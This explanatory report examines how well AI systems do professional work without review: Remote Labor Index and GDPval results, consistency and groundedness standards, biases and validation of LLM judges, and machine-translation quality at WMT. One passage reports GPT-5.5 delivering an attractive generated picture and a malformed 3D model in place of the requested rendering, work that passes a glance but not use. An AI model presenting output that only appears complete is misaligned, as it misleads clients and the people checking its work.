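Some of the failures were easy to prevent. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The squares disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to check its work carefully and look at images of the finished pages. The new instructions also raised its win rate by five percentage points. A quality score therefore applies to a model together with its instructions and tools, so the shop should repeat its own test whenever it changes any of them.

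### Work a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, gives a much harsher assessment. It is based on 240 projects, most of them past work by freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

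Evaluators compare the AI's deliverable with the professional's. The AI's work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional quality.

Three evaluators judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but almost every deliverable failed in the first round, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited every deliverable that passed, which makes false acceptances less of a concern.

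When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent (a model that can use software tools over many steps) passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved it, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, showed the same ranking in late July. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

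Better models account for only part of the increase. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the relevant software. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each deliverable, and the agent that had produced it made revisions until the second agent approved the work or the budget ran out.

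Many of the early failures would have been obvious to any client. In the first round, 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Some newer failures are harder to see. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce realistic pictures of it from a 3D model. Instead, it made an attractive picture with an image generator and delivered a malformed 3D model. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work and discovered the problem when someone tried to use the model.

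### Why the results differ

| | MIT FutureTech ratings | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | Workers with at least six months' experience | Experts in the occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
| Question | Would a manager accept it without edits? | Is it at least as good as the expert's work? | Is it as good as the professional's work, and would a client accept it? |
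| Work | Short written answers | Mostly research and writing, often as office files | Mostly multimedia projects |
| Human time | Median 2.75 hours | Mean 7 hours | Median 11.5 hours, mean 28.9 |
| Result | 60% across all models; just over 70% for the best models on 90-minute tasks in 2025 | 74% in February 2026 | 15.8% in July 2026 |

The type of work probably explains most of the gap between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to longer tasks and partly to models' weakness with images, sound and video. In the July results, however, the models' success rose slightly as projects got longer, which counts against the first explanation. The Center for AI Safety notes that models still can't transcribe music, which is quick work for a skilled professional, but can finish in minutes some coding jobs that would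 take a person hours.

The selection of projects also matters. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that their evaluators couldn't examine in a web browser, which is one reason so many of the remaining projects are visual. They also excluded jobs that require contact with a client, such as customer service. GDPval does include some correspondence, such as a task in which a service representative at a government agency answers a question about a retirement savings plan by email. That task is far closer to the shop's work than an animated advertisement is.

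The judges' instructions and time also matter. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index judge as a paying client would, but in the first round they spent an average of only 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. That is long enough to notice an amateurish drawing but perhaps not a wrong measurement. GDPval's experts spent much longer, but Brand and Burnham say it is unclear what OpenAI did to stop them judging by superficial qualities.

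All three projects give the model a complete request and judge a single result, but real customers leave out details. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse with less context, so the shop should expect worse results on an email that says only "it still hasn't come".

The shop can use the same methods on its own correspondence. It could take 300 past emails, have the model answer them, and mix its replies with the employees' original ones. An experienced employee who doesn't know who wrote each reply would then check it against the order record and decide whether to send it unedited. For each rejected reply, the employee would also judge what harm it would have caused. If 97% of the model's replies pass and 96% of the employees' do, the model's pass rate is no longer the main objection to dropping review. The manager should then check whether any of the model's nine failures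 is worse than the mistakes employees make.

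## Consistency, traceable sources and automated judges

Suppose 97% of the model's replies to the shop's 300 test emails pass. The model answered each email only once, so the manager can't tell whether it would handle the same emails correctly tomorrow. The figure also doesn't show whether the policies the replies mention exist, or whether the shop could have spotted the nine bad replies before an employee read them. Grading hundreds of replies against order records takes days, so the shop may want a second language model to do it, but this helps only if that model's verdicts are accurate enough.

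### The same email twice

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each of $T$ tasks several times and let $\hat{p}_t$ be the share of runs of task $t$ that succeed. Outcome consistency is then

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2.$$

Unlike average accuracy, the measure shows whether a model keeps failing on the same emails. If a model answers 90% of the shop's emails correctly every time and always fails on the other 10%, every $\hat{p}_t$ is 0 or 1 and its consistency is 1. If the model instead has a 10% chance of failing on each email, its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. A model that gets every email wrong every time also scores 1, so high consistency doesn't mean that the answers are right.

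Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also reworded the instructions, which matters to the shop because customers rarely send identical emails. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action, even if the replies are worded differently.

### A standard for production

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, combined several of these concerns into a pass-or-fail standard for regulated financial firms. A system must pass four tests:

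| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At least 99% of elements are correct, across all cases and repeats |
| Reproducibility | Identical input gives identical output |
| Groundedness | At least 95% of cited passages occur in the source document |
| Detectability | A correct element has a higher stated confidence than an incorrect one at least 70% of the time |

An element is one checkable part of an output, such as a management fee. Guessing would give 50% on the detectability test.

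Ahuja tested six document workflows on four models in three setups, and ran each of the 72 configurations three times. The first setup asked only for the task. The second also asked for sources and a stated confidence for each element, and the third added a pass in which the model checked its own work. Of the 72 configurations, 57 met the standard of a typical demonstration, which is one fully correct run on one case, and 32 met the production standard.

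Of the 25 configurations that passed only the demonstration, 22 had accuracy problems, but only two of those had no other problem. The remaining three were accurate enough and failed only because repeat runs gave different results, which a single run can't show.

| Workflow | Accuracy | Agreement between repeat runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extract 12 fields from fund terms | 100% | 99.3% |
| Screen names against a list | 98.3% | 100% |
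| Summarise a filing, with sources | 96.4% | Not assessed |
| Classify clients under a regulation | 88.9% | 96.9% |
| Compare terms across four filings | 88.1% | 53.3% |
| Reconcile a balance with a list of transactions | 79.9% | 90.6% |

Field extraction only requires finding a value and copying it, while reconciliation requires adding up 15 to 24 transactions, deciding whether the result matches the stated balance, and giving any difference. One openly available model lowered the reconciliation average by scoring 31.9%. The other three scored between 91.7% and 98.6%, still short of the required 99%. The weak model did about as well as chance at saying whether the balance matched and far worse at finding the difference, so it would look competent half the time in a demonstration that asked only the yes-or-no question. At the shop, copying an order number resembles extraction, and working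 out a partial refund on a discounted order resembles reconciliation.

### How much a person still has to check

Ahuja then estimated the review burden, the share of elements a person would still have to check if at most 1% could be wrong. The reviewer starts with the lowest-confidence elements. Ahuja used half of the cases to find the confidence level at which the reviewer could stop, then tested that level on the other half.

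| Setup | Share to review | Configurations within the 1% limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Sources and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Sources, confidence and self-check | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The fall in human review from 100% to 49% is the paper's most useful result for a manager, but the 100% is partly an artefact. The plain setup states no confidence, so the calculation has no cutoff for ending review and sends everything to the reviewer. Yet field extraction was fully accurate in every setup, including the plain one. A firm that knew this could release those fields unread based on the type of task alone, without a confidence score.

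The 44% figure also makes the self-check look better than it is. Ahuja calculates that even a reviewer who knew where the errors were would have had to check 47% of elements in that setup to stay within the limit, so part of the saving probably came from missed errors. On summaries of real filings, correct elements had higher stated confidence than incorrect ones only 52% of the time, so the confidence scores were almost useless there.

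Ahuja, the study's only author, chose the four thresholds, and the paper presents them as one practitioner's view. A program generated the documents for four of the six workflows, so the correct answers are known but the documents are tidier than real ones. Even so, one answer key was wrong, and for a while two models lost marks for correct answers. The survival rate of 56% would change with a different threshold or set of tasks, so it is a poor guide to results at other firms. The gap between copying and calculating is a better guide, and a firm can check for it cheaply by running each test case three times.

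### When the source exists but doesn't support the claim

Ahuja's groundedness test checks only that a cited passage occurs in the document. A reply that quoted the shop's real 30-day return rule to refuse a refund for a faulty jumper would pass, even though a different rule covers faults.

This kind of failure is common in research reports that models write from web searches. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked the citations of 14 models. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% led to a relevant page, but the pages supported only 48% of the claims attached to them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 77%. More searching lowered the share of supported claims, which for GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 17% when it could make 150 tool calls instead of two.

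Those figures may be somewhat too harsh. The software attached each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, so it may have tested sources against sentences they were not meant to support. A language model also did the grading, although the researchers adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand.

Commercial models and research agents invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). A simple program can catch invented addresses and confirm that a quoted rule appears in the shop's returns policy, but a person or a language model has to decide whether the rule applies to the customer's jumper.

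### How LLM judges grade, and what sways them

An LLM judge is a language model that grades language-model output. It receives the task, the output and grading instructions, and returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. To catch wrong refunds, the judge also needs the shop's order record.

Irrelevant features of an answer can change an automated judge's verdict. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) altered one such feature at a time and counted how many more verdicts changed than when the judge saw the same prompt again. They compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

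| What the researchers changed | Effect on the 2026 judges |
|---|---|
| Order of the two answers | At most 6 extra changes per 100 verdicts, compared with 37 and 21 for the 2024 judges |
| Claim that most people prefer the worse answer | No clear bias |
| Padding added to the better answer | All five penalised it |
| Better answer rewritten in an emotional tone | As strong an effect as in 2024 |
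| Invented citation added to the better answer | As strong an effect as in 2024 |

The effect of tone is a problem for a shop whose replies should sound sympathetic. But the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, which would have given the judges some reason to mark them down. The judges may also be right to penalise an invented citation.

Position bias still affects some automated judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping the order of two summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of four judges' verdicts when they had to pick a winner. Those judges include older models such as DeepSeek-V3.1, and two summaries of the same text may be so similar that their order determines the verdict. The remedy is to ask for a verdict in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as a tie.

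Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't reveal a consistent bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its verdicts almost perfectly but chose one of the two positions about 62% of the time. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and often they don't. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Judges also tend to favour their own outputs, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls self-preference, so the shop has a reason to use a different company's model as the judge.

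### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

The obvious test is how often the judge agrees with an employee, but the result can mislead. If 90% of replies are acceptable, a judge that accepts everything agrees with the employee 90% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For the judge that accepts everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0.

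Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on a popular benchmark corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of that drop, since their own estimate of one-third for chance agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably arises because their percentage leaves out comparisons that people judged to be ties, while their kappa apparently includes them. Their advice to report kappa is still sound.

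Neither number shows how well a judge has to do. Employees disagree with each other too, so no judge can agree with all of them. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) pass a judge if it agrees with a group of employees about as well as a typical member agrees with the rest.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each mark the same 100 replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and the judge does too.

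1. Set Ana aside. For each reply, see whether her mark or the judge's agrees with more of the other two employees' marks. Say Ana does better on 10 replies, the judge does better on 6, and they tie on 84.
2. Count ties for both sides. Ana is at least as good as the judge on 94% of replies, and the judge is at least as good as Ana on 90%. The gap is 0.04.
3. Choose how large a gap to allow, given that the judge is much cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. The shop's employees are skilled, so the allowance is 0.15.
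4. Test whether the gap is reliably below the allowance. Score each reply 1 if Ana did better, −1 if the judge did and 0 for a tie. The standard deviation of these scores is 0.4, so

$$t = \frac{0.04 - 0.15}{0.4/\sqrt{100}} = -2.75,$$

which gives a p-value of about 0.004. The judge wins against Ana.

5. Repeat the steps for Ben and Carla. Say the judge does better than Ben on 5 replies and better than Carla on 1, while each of them does better than the judge on 10. The p-values are about 0.006 and 0.032.
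6. Correct for having run three tests. The recommended correction compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of about 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Carla's is too high, so the judge wins against two of the three employees.
7. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of them. Here it does.

The number 10 appears for all three employees because it counts the replies on which the judge disagreed with all of them. A judge can therefore pass despite disagreeing with all three employees on one reply in ten. The basic test also gives the same result whether those ten were bad replies that the judge accepted or good replies that it rejected. The manager should read them before trusting a judge that has passed.

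Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 examples, and their test requires the same people to rate every example. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which all three researchers wrote with others, removes that restriction. In this version, the judge replaces one of three human ratings for each item, and it passes if the results reliably show that disagreement rises by less than about 10%. About 100 items are often enough. The human raters must agree noticeably more than they would by chance, because otherwise there is little shared standard for the judge to preserve.

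Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 35.3% of the combinations, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each. Many of the models were small, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 datasets with at least one prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model tested on restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on persuasiveness. One image dataset had known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

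### An audit of accepted outputs

An audit from October 2026 shows how much an untested LLM judge can disagree with people, even with a strict pass mark. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and the research group AI4Bharat translated English test questions into Indian languages. An LLM judge scored each translation, listed its errors, and accepted only those with at least 98 points out of 100. It accepted 89.8% on the first attempt. A model then corrected the rest, and the judge accepted 48.5% of those.

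Native speakers reviewed a random 20% of the translations the judge accepted and found 73.1% valid. Errors in the rest included mistranslations, missing content and untranslated English terms. The share found valid ranged from 46.6% in Tamil to 95.9% in Nepali, so checking only Nepali would have overstated the judge's overall accuracy. Reviewers also found that 45.2% of the translations the judge still rejected after correction were acceptable.

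Raising the pass mark might not have helped, because a judge that misses an error gives the translation a high score. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found the problem by having people read a sample of the accepted translations. If a shop reviews only the replies its judge rejects, it won't find such errors until customers complain.

### The case for and against leaving judgement to models

The most favourable evidence comes from *GPT as a Measurement Tool* (Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer, 2026). The researchers had OpenAI's models repeat more than 1,000 yes-or-no labelling tasks that people had already done, such as deciding whether a speech opposes immigration. The best models agreed with the human labels on 85% of texts in the median task, and on roughly 70% to 95% in the middle half of tasks. On 23 other measures with several human raters, GPT-5 matched the group's average opinion better than individual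 people did on 13, worse on 3, and about equally well on 7. OpenAI funded the research and employed two of the three authors, but the comparison covers too many datasets for a few flattering choices to explain the result.

In the weakest tenth of tasks in the same data, agreement was around 50% or lower, which for a yes-or-no question may be no better than guessing. A good median therefore isn't enough, because a manager who knew only the median wouldn't know whether the shop's own task was one of these.

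*Who Determines What Is Relevant?*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, argues against letting models alone decide which search results are relevant to a user. Its references end in 2023, and some of its objections depend on how good the models are. One is that a model would probably not reject a page on curing cancer with lemons, which is on topic but false. Other objections apply regardless of model quality. A judge may favour answers from a model like itself, and if the judge is the better model, it could write the answers instead.

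Checking a refund against the order record can be easier than writing the whole email. Such checks work best when the judge has information the writer lacked. In Ahuja's study, each model rechecked its own work against the same document. Accuracy changed in 15 comparisons and fell in 11 of them, though this could be due to chance.

Later work on search has reached the same main conclusion as the column. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) accepts that models can assess relevance, but recommends using them to reduce human effort rather than to replace people, because only users can determine what is useful to them. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) also concludes that models can't replace human assessors. When asked to mark the useful parts of a document, models often chose different passages than people did.

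Much of the disagreement arises because the verdicts are used for different purposes. Asirvatham and colleagues want measurements for research, where a few random mistakes among thousands of speeches barely affect an average. A shop can likewise use a judge to see whether its replies became less polite after a model update. But if it uses the judge to decide which replies to send, each wrongly accepted reply reaches a customer, and correct verdicts on other replies don't make up for it.

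## Translation quality across model generations

People have been testing machine translation for longer than any other kind of machine-written text. Researchers have scored it automatically for more than two decades, and since 2006 they have met every year at WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, to compare systems. To see what the scores mean, suppose the shop starts buying jumpers from a German supplier. The supplier writes in its German data sheets that a jumper must be washed by hand in cold water, and the manager wants to publish a model's English translation unchecked.

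### How translations are scored

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, measures how many word sequences a machine translation shares with a reference, usually a professional's translation of the same text. Let $p_n$ be the share of the machine translation's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},$$

where $B$ is a penalty for brevity, equal to 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference.

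Suppose the reference translation is "Wash the jumper by hand in cold water" and the model writes "hot" instead of "cold". Seven of its eight words match the reference, as do five of seven pairs, four of six triples and three of five four-word sequences. The product of these fractions is 1/4, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.71. "Hand-wash this sweater in cool water" is a correct translation, but it scores 0 because it shares only two words and no pairs with the reference. These scoring errors partly average out over thousands of sentences, but a shop translating care labels has to decide whether each label needs review.

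In 2020, researchers at the translation company Unbabel introduced COMET, a learned metric. It is a neural network trained on people's ratings of past translations to predict the rating a person would give a new one. It can therefore give "sweater" credit as a synonym for "jumper". Some learned metrics, such as CometKiwi, need only the source text and the translation.

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error and record its type and severity, and a formula adds up the penalties. For example, if the German says to wash a jumper by hand in cold water and dry it flat, and the model writes "Wash the jumper by hand in hot water and dry it flatly", the translators would mark "hot" and "flatly" as errors.

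| Marked word | Type of error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | Mistranslation | Critical | 10 |
| flatly | Grammar | Minor | 1 |

The sentence scores −11 with the weights used in *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026), which are 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (Lai and Li, 2026) instead starts from 10 and subtracts 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 per error, which would give this sentence 9.4 out of 10. Eleven minor errors would also score −11 on the first scale. The shop should therefore define its acceptance standard by the errors it allows, such as "no major or critical errors", rather than by a minimum score.

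WMT now mostly uses a quicker method, Error Span Annotation. Annotators mark minor and major errors without naming their type, then give the whole passage a score from 0 to 100.

### Where metrics and people disagree

Lai and Li had GPT-5.2 translate four editorials from the Spanish newspaper *El País* into Chinese. They used four kinds of instructions, each in three languages, so each row below covers 12 translations.

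| Instructions | BLEU | MQM score | Mistranslations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 48.8 | 7.84 | 0 |
| Task and where the text appeared | 48.4 | 8.30 | 3 |
| Task and the role of an expert translator | 48.3 | 8.35 | 3 |
| A full brief | 46.6 | 8.66 | 3 |

The BLEU ranking of the four kinds of instructions was exactly the reverse of the human annotators' ranking. Lai and Li attribute this to the use of a single reference translation, because a translation in a better Chinese editorial style matches fewer of the reference's words. The annotators scored the full brief best because it led to far fewer awkward phrases, but it produced three mistranslations and the plain request produced none. With only four editorials, this difference may be chance. If it held up, an editor might prefer the full brief when reading every draft but the plain request when reading none.

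Learned metrics can badly overrate a translation system. At WMT in 2025, automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in almost every language pair, including English to Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave its Egyptian Arabic 3.2 points out of 100 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Kocmi and colleagues suspect that the metrics overrated the system because its developers had used similar metrics to train it. They also note that systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic when asked for Egyptian.

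Kanojia and colleagues found the same kind of error on a larger scale. They used automatic metrics to select the best of seven models' translations for each of 3,277 documents. For 51 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, the selected translation was in fluent Russian. A simple language-identification program removed this problem, but no such program fixes the metrics' general weakness at judging single passages. When people preferred one of two translations, the rankings from three learned metrics matched their preference only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

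LLM judges and human annotators can rank translations differently. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the human annotators ranked human translations from scratch first, but the LLM judge gave them an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table. The judge gave machine translations that a person had corrected an average rank of 1.3.

### From the 2018 parity claim to GPT-4

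In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English, meaning that bilingual raters' scores for its translations and for professional translations did not differ statistically significantly. The raters saw one sentence at a time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators. The translators had no significant preference about accuracy when they saw isolated sentences, but they clearly preferred the human translations when they saw whole articles. Some errors only show up across several sentences. If a product page calls the same garment a jumper, then a pullover, then a cardigan, each sentence may look correct, but the customer can't tell which garment is for sale.

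Toral and colleagues found a second problem the same year. Half of the Chinese test articles had been translated from English, which made them easier to translate back. Human translators outperformed the machine on articles first written in Chinese. WMT's organisers now use texts in their original language and show annotators whole documents, so a parity result today is much stronger evidence than it was in 2018.

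The early GPT models did well mainly in widely used languages. In research that Lai and Li summarise, GPT-4 roughly matched Meta's specialised translation model NLLB on language pairs with plenty of training text, but did much worse on others. By 2024, the best systems' English–Spanish translations were close to flawless, according to *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024). Human translations still ranked in the top group in seven of that year's 11 language pairs.

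### The 2025 results by language pair

In 2025, human translations were in the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. The organisers had deliberately picked harder texts. In the table, a range such as 9–12 means annotators' scores did not reliably separate the human translation from those ranked near it.

| Language pair | Rank of human translation | Human score | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
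| English–Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| English–Estonian | 1 | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 1 | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 1 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Japanese–Chinese (MQM) | 1 | −3.5 | −4.4 |
| English–Korean (MQM) | 1–3 | −1.9 | −2.5 |
| English–Maasai | 2 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| English–Bhojpuri | 2–3 | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English–Czech | 3–4 | 84.5 | 88.7 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 4–6 | 90.1 | 92.9 |
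| English–Ukrainian | 5–8 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| English–Serbian | 6 | 88.7 | 94.2 |
| English–Russian | 9–11 | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech–German | 9–12 | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English–Chinese | 11–13 | 82.1 | 88.4 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system in 12 of these pairs. An English–Italian test had no human translation to compare with.

A low rank for the human translation may reflect the translator's quality as much as the machines'. Different agencies translated into different languages, and Kocmi and colleagues warn that the translations did not go through the checks usual for a sworn translation or a published book. The annotators' scores are also open to doubt. One person scored all of the Czech–German translations, and the correlation between annotators for English–Chinese was only 0.23. For Serbian, a researcher re-annotated 40 documents and found that the official annotators had marked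 some correct passages as errors and missed some non-existent words. Gemini still did better than the human translator, but it produced only seven error-free passages, compared with the human's three.

The amount of training text explains only part of the pattern. Human translators still led in Japanese and Korean, which have plenty of it, while Gemini beat them in Bhojpuri, which has little. The choice of model does matter more in smaller languages. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 was 9 points in Czech, 26 in Estonian and 30 in Icelandic. In Maasai, every translation was practically unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. Since the human translation also scored below 10, something may have been wrong with the test.

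### The 2026 results

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system, instead of first eliminating the weaker ones with automatic metrics. Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results from the released annotations, which cover 48 systems. Human translation from scratch came first overall. Human post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft, came eighth when passages are weighted equally and second when documents are. Weighting by document gives more weight to speech, where machines do worst, because a speech transcript counts as one passage and a software document as up to 37.

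Human translators' first place is less of a reversal than it seems. They took part in only six of the 16 language pairs that Kanojia and colleagues studied, and they had already won three of those six (English to Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese) in 2025. The annotators also scored different passages for different systems.

Translation quality in some smaller languages has caught up with that in Russian. The figures from Kanojia and colleagues imply that six of the strongest systems averaged between 81 and 83 points in Armenian and Kazakh, about the same as in Russian, and between 76 and 77 in Belarusian. Each language has its own annotators, so comparisons between languages are rough.

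The type of text makes a larger difference. The next table shows annotators' scores for the translations that Kanojia and colleagues selected from the seven models' output.

| Type of text | Average score | Passages below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 86.8 | 5.5% |
| News | 82.6 | 7.7% |
| Social media | 68.5 | 20.2% |
| Speech | 63.2 | 29.7% |

The automatic selection often picked a weak model's translation, so the best single systems do better than these results, especially on speech. But systems generally have more difficulty with documents that include a video or screenshot. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 74.7 on these and 88.6 on text-only documents.

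### Literary and legal text

Literary text had the highest scores of any text type in 2025. In English–Estonian, for example, the top score was 96.8 for literature and 71.0 for speech. These scores are not enough to justify publishing machine-translated novels without human review. The English literary sample was two chapters of one amateur story from a fan-fiction website, and the organisers selected the news and speech samples for difficulty but not this one. Kocmi and colleagues also acknowledge that annotators who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that is accurate but has lost the author's voice.

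The WMT results don't measure translation quality for contracts or court documents, because the organisers chose types of text that annotators could judge without specialist knowledge, which excludes law and medicine. In separate tests in 2025, even the best systems had trouble with specialised terminology in some language pairs. One wrong term in a contract can change who owes what, even if the rest of the translation reads well.

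### Translators who work with a model

Better models also help translators who still check the output. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators on freelance websites to translate short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text unaided, then five more with one of 13 models or, in the control group, with no model. Three experienced translators graded the results on a seven-point scale, and a grade of at least 6 earned a $2 bonus.

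Without a model, a text took ten minutes on average and earned a grade of 4.51. With a model, it took just under seven minutes and earned 4.71. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training them. For every tenfold increase in compute:

- translators took 12.3% less time
- grades rose by 0.25 points, or 0.18 standard deviations
- earnings per minute, including bonuses, rose by 16.1%

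Translators who had been slower than average on the first text cut their time by 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the faster ones.

None of this shows that the translator can be removed. Merali's graders never saw a model's unedited output, so nobody knows what grade it would have received. The translators may have spent their seven minutes correcting serious mistakes or polishing text that was already good enough, and either would produce the same saving. To find out, Merali would have needed to send some texts straight from the model to the graders. The experiment also used short texts. Its models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the largest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the unedited output of current models would probably earn a higher grade.

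### Unedited output, light post-editing and full post-editing

Translation agencies can correct a machine's draft instead of publishing it unchanged or translating from scratch. ISO 18587, a 2017 international standard, distinguishes two levels of this work, which is called post-editing.

| Level | What a person does | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited output | Nothing | Whatever the model produced |
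| Light post-editing | Corrects what would confuse or mislead a reader | A text that people can understand |
| Full post-editing | Also corrects terminology, grammar and style | A text comparable to a human translation |

The standard sets requirements only for full post-editing, but both full and light post-editing count as review. Light post-editing saves less work than its name suggests. In MQM terms, the editor may leave "flatly" alone but has to catch "hot", which requires comparing every line with the German.

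How much editing improves a translation depends on the draft. In a sample of commercial translations described in *LocQE* (2026), annotators preferred the human post-edit to the raw machine translation 61% of the time, preferred the raw version 14% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining quarter. So in about four cases out of ten, editing made no visible difference or made the translation worse. The shop could run the same comparison on its own pages before paying for full post-editing.

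Wikipedia's Content Translation tool gives volunteers a machine draft and calculates how much of it they have left unchanged. By default, the tool blocks publication if more than 95% of the draft is unmodified, and each language edition can set a stricter limit. English Wikipedia has long kept machine drafts switched off in the tool, and in its guidance it calls an unedited machine translation "worse than nothing". This kind of limit discourages people from publishing drafts they haven't read, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A volunteer can pass by swapping synonyms while leaving a mistranslation in place, or fail by checking a perfect draft and changing nothing.

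### Which translations can go out unread

The evidence for skipping review is strongest for ordinary written text in languages where the best systems score at least as well as professionals. In 2025, they did so when translating from English into Chinese, Czech, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian. The 2026 results for news and software are similar. The machine translations that Kanojia and colleagues selected scored 0.3 points above human post-editing on the same news passages, and 0.3 points above human translation from scratch on software. Neither difference is statistically significant.

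Annotators still marked an average of 0.55 major errors per passage in the selected machine translations, compared with 0.36 in human post-editing and 0.30 in human translation from scratch. As with employees' replies, the fair comparison is with the human work that a company already publishes unchecked. The model should make no more major errors than the company's translation agency, and no more harmful ones. Product descriptions, where a poor translation may only be clumsy, meet that condition more easily than dosage instructions, for which a US health rule may require a human check anyway.

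The 2025 results support keeping a translator for Icelandic, Estonian and Japanese when the translation must be as good as a professional's. Speech transcripts and social media posts need review in most languages, unless readers only want the gist. The WMT results give no grounds for dropping review of legal, medical or serious literary texts. Reviewers of Maasai translations would have to redo them from scratch.

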